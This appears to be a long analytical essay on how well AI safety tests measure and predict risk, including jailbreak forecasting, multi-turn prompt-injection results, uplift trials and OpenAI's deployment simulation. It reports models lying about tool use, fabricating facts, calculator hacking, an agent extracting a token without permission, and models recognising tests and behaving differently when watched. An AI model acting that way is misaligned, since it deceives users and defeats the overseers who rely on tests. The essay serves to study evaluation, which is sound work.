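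Jones and colleagues acknowledged that they studied attackers who don't adapt. A forecast for 100,000 independent prompts roughly describes 100,000 people who each try once. A real attacker reads the refusal, changes the request and tries again, so her hundredth prompt may be much better than her first. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives a formula for how the chance of success grows with repeated attempts, but it treats the chance per attempt as fixed for each request, so it covers attackers who keep trying but not those who learn from earlier attempts.

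Small changes in the wording of a harmful request can greatly change the chance that a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most successful of 25 rewordings. An attacker who found that wording and repeated it would have about a 95% chance of success within 14 tries.

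Schwarzer and Niekum measured how a change in attacks affects forecasts. They used the mildest family of attacks to forecast password leaks, then checked the forecast against stronger attacks. The squared error was 13.83, compared with 3.08 when the test and deployment contained the same mix of attacks. Retraining the model largely solved the problem, but only because they had samples of the stronger attacks to train on.

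An attacker also undermines the other two methods. The 6% chance of a new type of failure applies when failures occur in their usual mix, but an attacker deliberately looks for unseen types. Reweighting depends on one in 1,000 requests being about poison. If someone publishes a jailbreak, and poison requests become one in 100 and succeed half the time, the failure rate rises from one in 100,000 to one in 200.

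Software engineers have dealt with this by stating which attackers the estimate covers. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits its residual-risk estimate to attackers who have no more resources than the tester and no better fuzzer. AI developers could limit their estimates in a similar way, but doing so would exclude some of the people they most need to worry about. AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 even though OpenAI was also searching for them.

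### A model with new tools

Suppose the company later lets its chatbot order supplies online. In the original test, the probability that a prompt would lead the chatbot to buy an ingredient for poison gas was exactly zero, because it couldn't buy anything. The score in Jones's method is undefined at zero, so the method has no line to extend. The Good–Turing estimate of 6% doesn't cover such purchases either, since it came from failures that were possible without the tool. Reweighting would require dividing by zero, because the test contained no sessions with purchases.

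The company therefore has to test the chatbot again with the tool switched on. The old results may not apply even to conversations in which the chatbot buys nothing. A chatbot that can search a supplier's website might find information it previously lacked. It might also answer a question it used to refuse, because the question now looks like part of a routine order.

Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecasts after release, using prompts from real users. This would help if usage changes gradually, since the company could see the highest scores rising before a serious failure. It would give much less warning of an attacker who succeeds on the first day, or of a failure that becomes possible as soon as the company adds a tool.

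## Whether a test measures the danger it is named for

A company could forecast exactly how often its chatbot will refuse a request and still not know whether the chatbot is safe. Suppose it writes 200 messages like those people send when they are thinking about suicide, and calls the share that the chatbot refuses to answer a "self-harm safety score". The chatbot refuses all 200, and after release it also refuses every such message from real users. The forecast was correct, but the refusals left those users without the sympathy and directions to human help that they needed.

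This test predicts what happens after release very well (predictive validity), but it is a poor measure of the danger it is said to measure (construct validity). A better test might have psychologists judge whether each reply would help the person who wrote the message. That would measure the danger more directly, but it could still predict poorly if the chatbot treated real users differently from testers.

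Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) includes the problem with refusing every such message among its examples. Anthropic admits there that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Defining the behaviour precisely isn't enough to make such a score meaningful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine testers who count a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". The testers could apply that rule without error and still learn nothing about safety.

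Some newer tests no longer reward a chatbot for refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December that measures how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. But the article also mentions recent incidents in which models caused harm while pursuing goals that people had given them, and refusals have little to do with those incidents. OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal while researching medical spending, which no sensible chatbot would refuse to do. A model could therefore get the highest score on the index and still break into a government website. Artificial Analysis calls the index a first step, and "refusal index" would be a more accurate name for it.

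In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends treating safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. Both questions are useful when a company says its new model is harder to attack than the old one.

### Comparing attack success rates

A chatbot that attackers defeat 40% of the time is not necessarily safer than one they defeat 65% of the time. Chouldechova and her colleagues at Microsoft argue that many such comparisons are unsound because the two percentages measure different things. They compare the mistake to judging a new drug by how many patients survive two years and the old drug by how many survive three, a problem that testing more patients would not fix.

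Testers may be trying to make chatbots do different things. Chouldechova and her co-authors examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Each prompt was supposed to break the rules of a major AI company, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% on political prompts against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova's team found that answering one of the ten political prompts would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were fine. A chatbot that answers a harmless question hasn't failed, so a high success rate on these prompts is poor evidence of danger.

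The number of attempts matters even more. Strictly, an attack success rate is the share of attempts that work, but many published rates give the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked. A study by Huang and colleagues reported that a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests, whereas an established attack called GCG succeeded on 31%. For each request, they had counted a single response under GCG. Under their own method, they collected 392 responses and kept the one that looked most harmful. A request that works only 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with a probability of 98%:

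1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

Allowing more attempts can also change which of two systems looks safer. In an invented example, Chatbot A always answers 20 of 100 forbidden requests and never answers the other 80. Chatbot B has a 5% chance of answering any of the 100, each time somebody asks. If testers try each request K times, they should succeed on 1 − 0.95ᴷ of the requests to Chatbot B:

| Attempts per request | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
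|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 4 | 20% | 19% |
| 5 | 20% | 23% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% |
| 50 | 20% | 92% |

B looks safer with up to four attempts, and A looks safer from the fifth attempt onwards. B is therefore the better product if the company closes accounts after two forbidden requests, while A is better if attackers can keep trying. Both percentages are correct, but readers can't interpret either one unless the company also reports the number of attempts.

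Sending the same prompt repeatedly can produce much of the success that people attribute to clever jailbreaks. Chouldechova's team sent each of the 160 prompts, unaltered, 50 times to a version of Meta's Llama 2, at a setting that made its answers unusually random. At least one of the 50 answers counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier comparison had scored 88% against the same model. The two teams used different judges to decide what counted as a success, so the five-point difference doesn't mean much.

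### Mistakes by the judge

The judge is often another AI model, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. If it has a detection rate (the share of real successes that it recognises) and a false alarm rate (the share of failed attacks that it marks as successes), then on average

measured rate = detection rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies about 80% of the answers from each correctly. The measured success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge's mistakes mostly lower the first rate and raise the second. The judge catches 76% of successful attacks on the first system and counts 16% of failed attacks as successes, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

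Some evidence suggests that judges treat models differently. Another team found that its judges frequently marked Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Anthropic cautions that an AI judge may also pass a harmful answer because the answer includes a warning, according to Business Standard. Developers can correct for these errors by checking a sample of each model's answers by hand, but Chouldechova's team found that studies rarely report a judge's accuracy separately for each model.

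### Single messages and whole conversations

Anthropic's recommendations also cover faults that single-message tests can't reveal, like the five-message gap in the chemistry chatbot's filter. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

Anthropic gives the example of a user who wants help with a romance scam, in which a swindler pretends to love someone to get their money. The user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks innocent, but together they show that the user is looking for vulnerable people to target. To test for this, Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and adapt to the answers of the model under test. Because the conversation can vary, testers run it repeatedly,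 and the model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

Anthropic offers this as advice from its own experience. Cisco, which sells security products, is a better source for measurements of how much conversations matter. It attacked 15 commercial models with 30,090 single messages and 1,456 conversations, and *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports that the two methods ranked the models differently. Against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, 34.05% of the single messages succeeded but only 7.89% of the conversations did, which Cisco says was the lowest conversation rate of any model. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from 18.1% for single messages to 73.3% for conversations, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. A customer who saw only the single-message results would have thought Gemini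 was safer than Nova.

Test results also depend on the model's settings. Switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its failure rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%, so two testers using different settings could report very different results for the same model.

Testing whole conversations raises the problem of attempts again, because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a model would fail about 10% of conversations with five answers and 33% of those with 20. A developer could therefore improve its score by testing shorter conversations.

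### Harms that nobody put on the list

Before testing, somebody has to decide which harms, attackers and situations to include. Security researchers call these choices a threat model. Automated red-teaming can search a threat model much faster than people can, but a program that looks for better ways of extracting poison recipes will not reveal that the threat model omits a harm such as stalking.

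Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a test considers and the people who use the system. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, had a similar gap because manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. The devices worked for light-skinned people, but a 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen in Black patients nearly three times as often as in white patients. Repeating the calibration on more light-skinned volunteers would not have revealed this.

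To see whether something similar happens with language models, Gaikwad gave a small open-weight Llama model requests from the HarmBench benchmark in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. One program translated the requests, and another judged the answers. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English, so anyone testing only in English would have reported no failures. In the other languages it gave five to eight unsafe answers per language, or 35 out of 375 in total (9.3%).

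Gaikwad first tried 100 requests but dropped 25 that concerned copyright. The model would reproduce English song lyrics on request but failed to do so in Yoruba because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics at all. These requests therefore measured its command of Yoruba, though the failures might have looked like better behaviour.

The experiment is small, and Gaikwad describes it as an existence proof. No Yoruba speaker checked the answers that the judging program marked as unsafe. If the program wrongly flagged 9.3% of answers outside English and none in English, it would have produced the same result for a model that never gave an unsafe answer. Gaikwad regards the figures as a lower bound because machine translation loses slang and local references, but false alarms would make them too high. The statistical test (p = 0.0013) also treats the 375 results as independent, although they come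 from the same 75 requests in five translations. Still, finding failures in all five languages is a good reason to pay native speakers to check the answers.

Developers could fill such gaps after release by adding the failures that users report to the test. Gaikwad points out that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so a failure in Yoruba is less likely to reach them. The corrections may therefore miss the same people the original test left out.

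Kaur's comparison of benchmark prompts with real users' questions suggests that AdvBench and HarmBench cover a narrow range of what ordinary people type, but it can't show how well they cover what attackers type. Similarity of wording is also only a rough measure of coverage, because a hundred differently worded requests for the same poison would look varied but cover only one harm.

### When an easier task stands in for a dangerous one

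Because testers can't ask a volunteer to make a nerve agent with a chatbot's help, they use a proxy, such as an exam on chemical synthesis or a harmless laboratory procedure that needs similar skills. If the chatbot does badly, they conclude that it couldn't help someone make a nerve agent.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that failing a proxy task shows a system can't do the dangerous task only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If there is another way to do the dangerous task, failing the proxy proves little.

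Suppose the company tests whether its chatbot can plan the synthesis of a toxic gas from common chemicals. The chatbot gets nearly every step wrong, and the company reports that it can't help a poisoner. But a factory near the poisoner's home stores the gas in cylinders, and the chatbot is very good at finding out when the night guard changes shift. The test measured the chatbot's chemistry fairly but missed the danger, because a poisoner who can steal the gas doesn't need to make it.

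Safeguards can fail in the same way. In SC Media's account of the Cisco tests, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time when made in a single message and 24.7% of the time when made over a conversation. Treating resistance to single messages as proof of resistance to misuse would have overlooked the attacks made through conversation.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify a proxy for human misuse if they understand the possible methods as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify one for an AI system acting on its own, because the system might use a method that wouldn't occur to a person. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how often proxies fail.

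*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests checking proxies against each other. Researchers would describe many tasks along common dimensions and see whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. The paper proposes an R² above 0.25 as an example of a passing threshold. That would exclude useless proxies, but a proxy could pass while leaving almost three-quarters of the variation in the other results unexplained. Researchers would still have to assume that the dangerous task resembles the harmless ones on which they checked the proxy.

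### Measuring uplift

A red-teamer usually stops once the chatbot has written something harmful. Her report doesn't show whether the reader could have found the same thing with a search engine, or could have done anything with it. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the other means available. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring it as a ratio:

uplift = performance with AI / performance without AI

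If 15% of people complete a task with a chatbot and 10% complete it with ordinary tools, the ratio is 1.5. When nobody succeeds without AI but somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the system has given people a new ability. In a small study, an infinite ratio could easily be luck. If 5% of people can do the task unaided, a group of ten working without AI will have no successes about 60% of the time.

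*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to learn the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 people chosen at random could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

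The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions, with no protocols and no teaching beyond safety and a short course on using chatbots. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The three tasks in the core sequence were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and getting cells to produce a virus that scientists commonly use to carry genes. The study also included a preliminary task in measuring small volumes of liquid and a later one in measuring RNA.

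Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had chosen this measure in advance, and it showed no sign that AI helped.

There were hints of a benefit in other results. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

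After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval and about an 86% probability that AI provides any benefit. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. These estimates use more of the data than the main comparison does, but they are weaker evidence than a planned result would be because Hong and colleagues devised the analysis after the trial.

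### From written tests to the laboratory bench

Hong and colleagues chose these models because they did well on written biology tests. Leading models now outscore experts on some of these tests. If written scores translated directly into uplift for novices, the AI group should have done much better. Before the trial, the researchers planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Biologists and experienced forecasters expected 27% and 12%. All of them overestimated both groups, and the predicted doubling didn't appear.

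The participants' records suggest why. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and a novice may not recognise such a mistake or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video makes it easier to learn what healthy cells look like. An expert could catch more of the errors, so a high score on a written test may be a better measure of how useful a model is to a trained biologist than to a beginner.

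The trial does not rule out uplift. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If the internet group's 6.6% completion rate was typical, the confidence interval includes an increase to about 17% with AI. Participants may also have got less out of the models than more practised users would. Four in ten never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, although heavier users did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

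The trial also did not reproduce a real attempt to build a dangerous virus. The researchers supplied a working laboratory, simplified some steps, and let people attempt the tasks separately. A real attempt would also involve obtaining materials and making all the steps work together, and AI might help more or less with those than with the tasks tested. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

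For a company deciding whether to release a model, a high score on a written test is therefore a reason to take precautions or run a laboratory trial, but it doesn't estimate how many more people could build a weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly argues that existing tests don't provide strong evidence that AI enables amateurs to develop bioweapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in adding stricter protections because the tests made the risk plausible.

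The 2025 results are weak evidence about current models. According to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, the company says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but it can't give the same assurance about today's models. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 included a planning exercise on viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model, according to a company statement quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the blogger thezvi. But no plan scored above three out of ten for feasibility, and people's guesses about how they would have done without AI are a poor substitute for a control group without it. In Hong's trial, the internet group grew more convinced over the weeks that AI would have helped them, while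 the people who had AI grew less convinced that it did.

Repeating the trial for each new model would be difficult. The original took eight weeks, and by the time it ended, OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a newer model.

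## Whether test results predict behaviour after release

Developers can directly check how well a test predicts a model's behaviour after release. Before release, a company records how often it expects each kind of failure, and afterwards it compares those forecasts with the actual rates. OpenAI has made the most thorough public attempt. Its forecasts did well by some measures, but overall they did no better than assuming that a new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

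### What a fair check needs

A fair check of a forecast compares it with a simple baseline. Suppose the chemistry company forecasts that its new chatbot will give dangerous advice in 20 of every 100,000 replies, and later counts 22. The forecast was close, but if the old chatbot's rate was 21, an employee who had never seen the new one could have come closer by assuming that nothing would change.

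The company also has to commit to its forecast before it sees the outcome, or it could try ten methods and publish only the most accurate forecast. Researchers guard against this by preregistering, or filing their predictions and scoring rules in advance. They should count failures the same way before and after release, since a stricter grader could double the count even if the system's behaviour hadn't changed. They should also publish their misses, because nobody can judge a method from its best forecasts alone.

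Even a company that does all this can check forecasts only for models that it releases unchanged. If a forecast is so alarming that engineers retrain the model, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method that OpenAI now uses alongside its other tests. It works like this:

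1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of known ones.
5. Have an AI grader count how many replies show each kind. The resulting rates are the forecast.
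6. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare.

Most safety tests use prompts chosen because they were likely to cause trouble. Deployment simulation instead uses whatever people happened to ask, so its failure rates can serve directly as forecasts of how often a model will fail after release.

The researchers studied four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content or conversation, such as hate, help with violent crime, and encouragement of a user's delusions. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing the results of a web search.

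The main test used GPT-5.4, and the researchers made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively. They compared the simulation with two baselines, the previous model's rate and an existing OpenAI test called Challenging Prompts. Challenging Prompts consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and it covered only nine of the 20 categories.

### How the forecasts did

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In the nine categories that both methods covered, the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), including all seven (54%) that Challenging Prompts got right.

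Three of those five cases concerned extremism. No model failed any of the challenging prompts on extremism, so that test predicted no change. But in real use, the failure rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, then fell, then rose again.

When the changes were smaller, neither method did much better than chance. The simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in nine.

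Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three models. This is less impressive because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, and they tend to stay that way from model to model. Knowing, for example, that ChatGPT misreports its work far more often than it promotes extremism is enough to achieve a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that simply repeat GPT-5.2's rates.

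The next table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4. All rates are per 100,000 replies, as measured by the grader.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
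| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers had expected the simulation to predict misbehaviour better than the previous model's rates did. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so this is no evidence of an overall advantage. The scoring rule gives a lot of weight to common misbehaviour. The simulation's poor forecast for fabricated facts roughly cancelled out its excellent one for lying about tools, and calculator hacking then made its average score the worse of the two.

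The simulation's estimate was closer than the old rate to the rate after release in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues emphasise the first group, which is reasonable because developers most need warning of large changes. However, nobody knows before release which rates will change, and a baseline that assumes no change is bound to do badly where the change is large. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5, but notes that occasional large errors make it hard to know whether a predicted jump is real.

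### Forecasts revised after release

The team filed its first forecasts in early March 2026. After GPT-5.4 came out, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. According to the paper, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The team therefore made the forecasts in the table without knowing the outcomes, but finished them after the model's release.

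The original forecasts did not clearly beat either the previous model's rates (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). The revised forecasts beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006) but still did not clearly beat the previous model's rates (p = 0.20).

The researchers found two mistakes in their baselines, and correcting each one made the simulation look worse. The final p-values were 0.66 and 0.047. The researchers don't count the second as confirming their prediction, because they found and corrected the mistakes after seeing the outcomes. Publishing this history makes the study more believable, and few safety tests come with a similar record.

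OpenAI had already used the first forecasts in deciding to release the model. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes them as a pilot and concludes that "very significant increases" in misbehaviour were unlikely. After release, four of the study's 20 kinds of misbehaviour were at least 2.5 times as common as with GPT-5.2. It is a matter of judgment whether these increases were very significant, since even the most common kind appeared in only about 0.3% of replies.

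### The largest miss

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so a developer using the forecast would have expected the rate to fall, but it roughly tripled.

To find the cause of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the users' requests were the same, any difference between the replayed and real rates had to come from the simulation, for instance from tools that worked differently. These differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

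The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from that used to run ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed. That is encouraging, because engineers can repair software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the researchers reached this diagnosis after the forecasting error, and only new forecasts can confirm it. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts for the next model, but it still called the method experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases".

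Misbehaviour rates can also change while the model stays the same. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the models' instructions during deployment. The team measured GPT-5.4's misbehaviour in its second and third weeks of use, so a forecast that was accurate for those weeks could have been wrong by summer.

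### What the grader cannot see

The same AI grader produces both the forecast and the outcome. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means the grader's blind spots don't show up as errors.

Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 replies from the chemistry chatbot contain dangerous advice, and the grader detects only 20 of them. Using this grader, the company forecasts a rate of about 20 before release and measures about 20 afterwards. It can truthfully report an almost perfect forecast, although the real rate is five times as high. If the grader can't detect a certain kind of failure, the forecast and the measured rate for that kind will both be zero.

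Comparing forecasts with outcomes therefore tests whether the simulated conversations resemble real ones, but not whether the grader is accurate. Somebody has to test the grader separately, for example by having people check its decisions or planting known faults. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, though they note that the measurements may still be imperfect. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI suspected that its method of removing personal details from conversations was causing false alarms about fabricated facts.

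Several graders also depend on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates the model knew the claim was untrue. If a later model wrote down such knowledge less often, the forecast and the measured rate would both fall, even if users received as many falsehoods as before. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, so this could already be affecting comparisons between models.

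Misbehaviour rates also don't measure harm. A reply that helps somebody plan an assault counts the same as one that passes off arithmetic as a web search. The researchers didn't study what users did with the replies. They also left out business customers, software developers who connect to the models directly, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, so the forecasts don't cover everyone who could be harmed.

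### Rare catastrophes and new tools

Williams and colleagues say the method will probably miss rare catastrophes. If a disastrous failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of containing none. OpenAI did not expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Oversampling risky conversations could make rarer failures measurable, but not those that only a new tool makes possible. OpenAI therefore regards the simulation as an addition to red-teaming.

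The method can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, but the evidence for this is limited. The team predicted that no new kind would occur in GPT-5.4 more often than about three times in 100,000 replies, and its search of real conversations found none. That conclusion assumes that the search would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 samples. The only direct evidence that it can detect new kinds comes from a single, relatively common behaviour, calculator hacking, which it would have found before the release of GPT-5.1.

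Replaying the work of agents is harder. An agent may use hundreds of tools, and the files and websites it used last month may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another AI model imitate the tools, and gives it the original session and a copy of the code as it was at the time. When a judge model had to pick out the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. When the imitating model lacked these aids, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time.

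OpenAI later used this approach to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 on 54,218 programming tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Its monitor flagged 34 Astra sessions and 73 GPT-5.6 sessions for serious misbehaviour, such as extracting a password-like token without permission. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers set different tasks.

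### A version that outsiders can run

Because only OpenAI can replay its private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its participants got free use of ChatGPT and agreed to have their chats published. With 100,000 of these conversations for each of three models, their forecasts of misbehaviour rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time.

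Sheahan and Carroll's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of those rates. If a behaviour occurs ten times in 100,000 replies, a forecast within that range could be anywhere from about one to 110.

The forecasts were far worse for six categories connected with agents' work, including lying about tools and claiming to have completed a task, with errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few enormous misses probably account for much of this, since most of the forecasts were close. WildChat contains little work of this kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% contained only a greeting. An outside auditor could use WildChat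 to roughly estimate how often a chatbot writes something hateful, but shouldn't rely on it to predict whether an agent will lie about its work.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader made the forecasts only somewhat worse on average, but Sheahan and Carroll found that forecast errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four developers. For the 11 models that also appeared in an earlier ranking by Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.973). Petri uses invented scenarios designed to bring out serious misbehaviour, such as deception and undermining human oversight, so the match may mean that ordinary chats reveal more about serious risks than one would expect. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest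 that the rankings may match because both mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up. Agreement between two tests doesn't show that either predicts behaviour in real use, and Sheahan and Carroll had no private data from the other developers to check this.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It can make test results a poor guide to behaviour after release, because a model could behave well whenever it detects a test and differently otherwise. If the chemistry chatbot refuses every request that looks like a test but answers one real request in 100, adding more test prompts will only produce more refusals.

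Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can often tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues ran the same kind of check on GPT-5.2 by giving a separate copy of the model complete transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or a real user. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved users trying out the model or asking for homework help. It labelled about 5.1% of the transcripts from deployment simulation as tests, nearly the same rate as for real use.

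The difference is large, but many of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer under a particular file name. Recognising a mathematics exam gives a model little reason to misbehave elsewhere. The detector also answered a direct question, whereas a model at work would have to notice the test without being asked.

The researchers therefore looked at what GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning without being asked. It mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from tests of its honesty and obedience, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. In 62% to 76% of samples from the same tests, and in 0.12% of real conversations, it reasoned about how somebody might grade or oversee it.

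Later models seem to recognise tests more often. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that in 41.1% of samples Astra said it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Deployment simulation has also become easier for models to spot. On the replayed programming tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 and 0.76% for the models that originally did the work. Those were a mix of models, which may explain part of the difference.

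Testers can avoid some of this by checking how easily models recognise their tests as tests before relying on them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides software for doing so with many existing benchmarks. But later models may recognise a test that no current model does.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test can change how a model behaves, but doesn't necessarily do so. The best evidence of an effect comes from experiments that change what the model believes. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo in which researchers saw more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they introduced reasoning about being evaluated. In that case, an ordinary test would have made the model look safer than it was.

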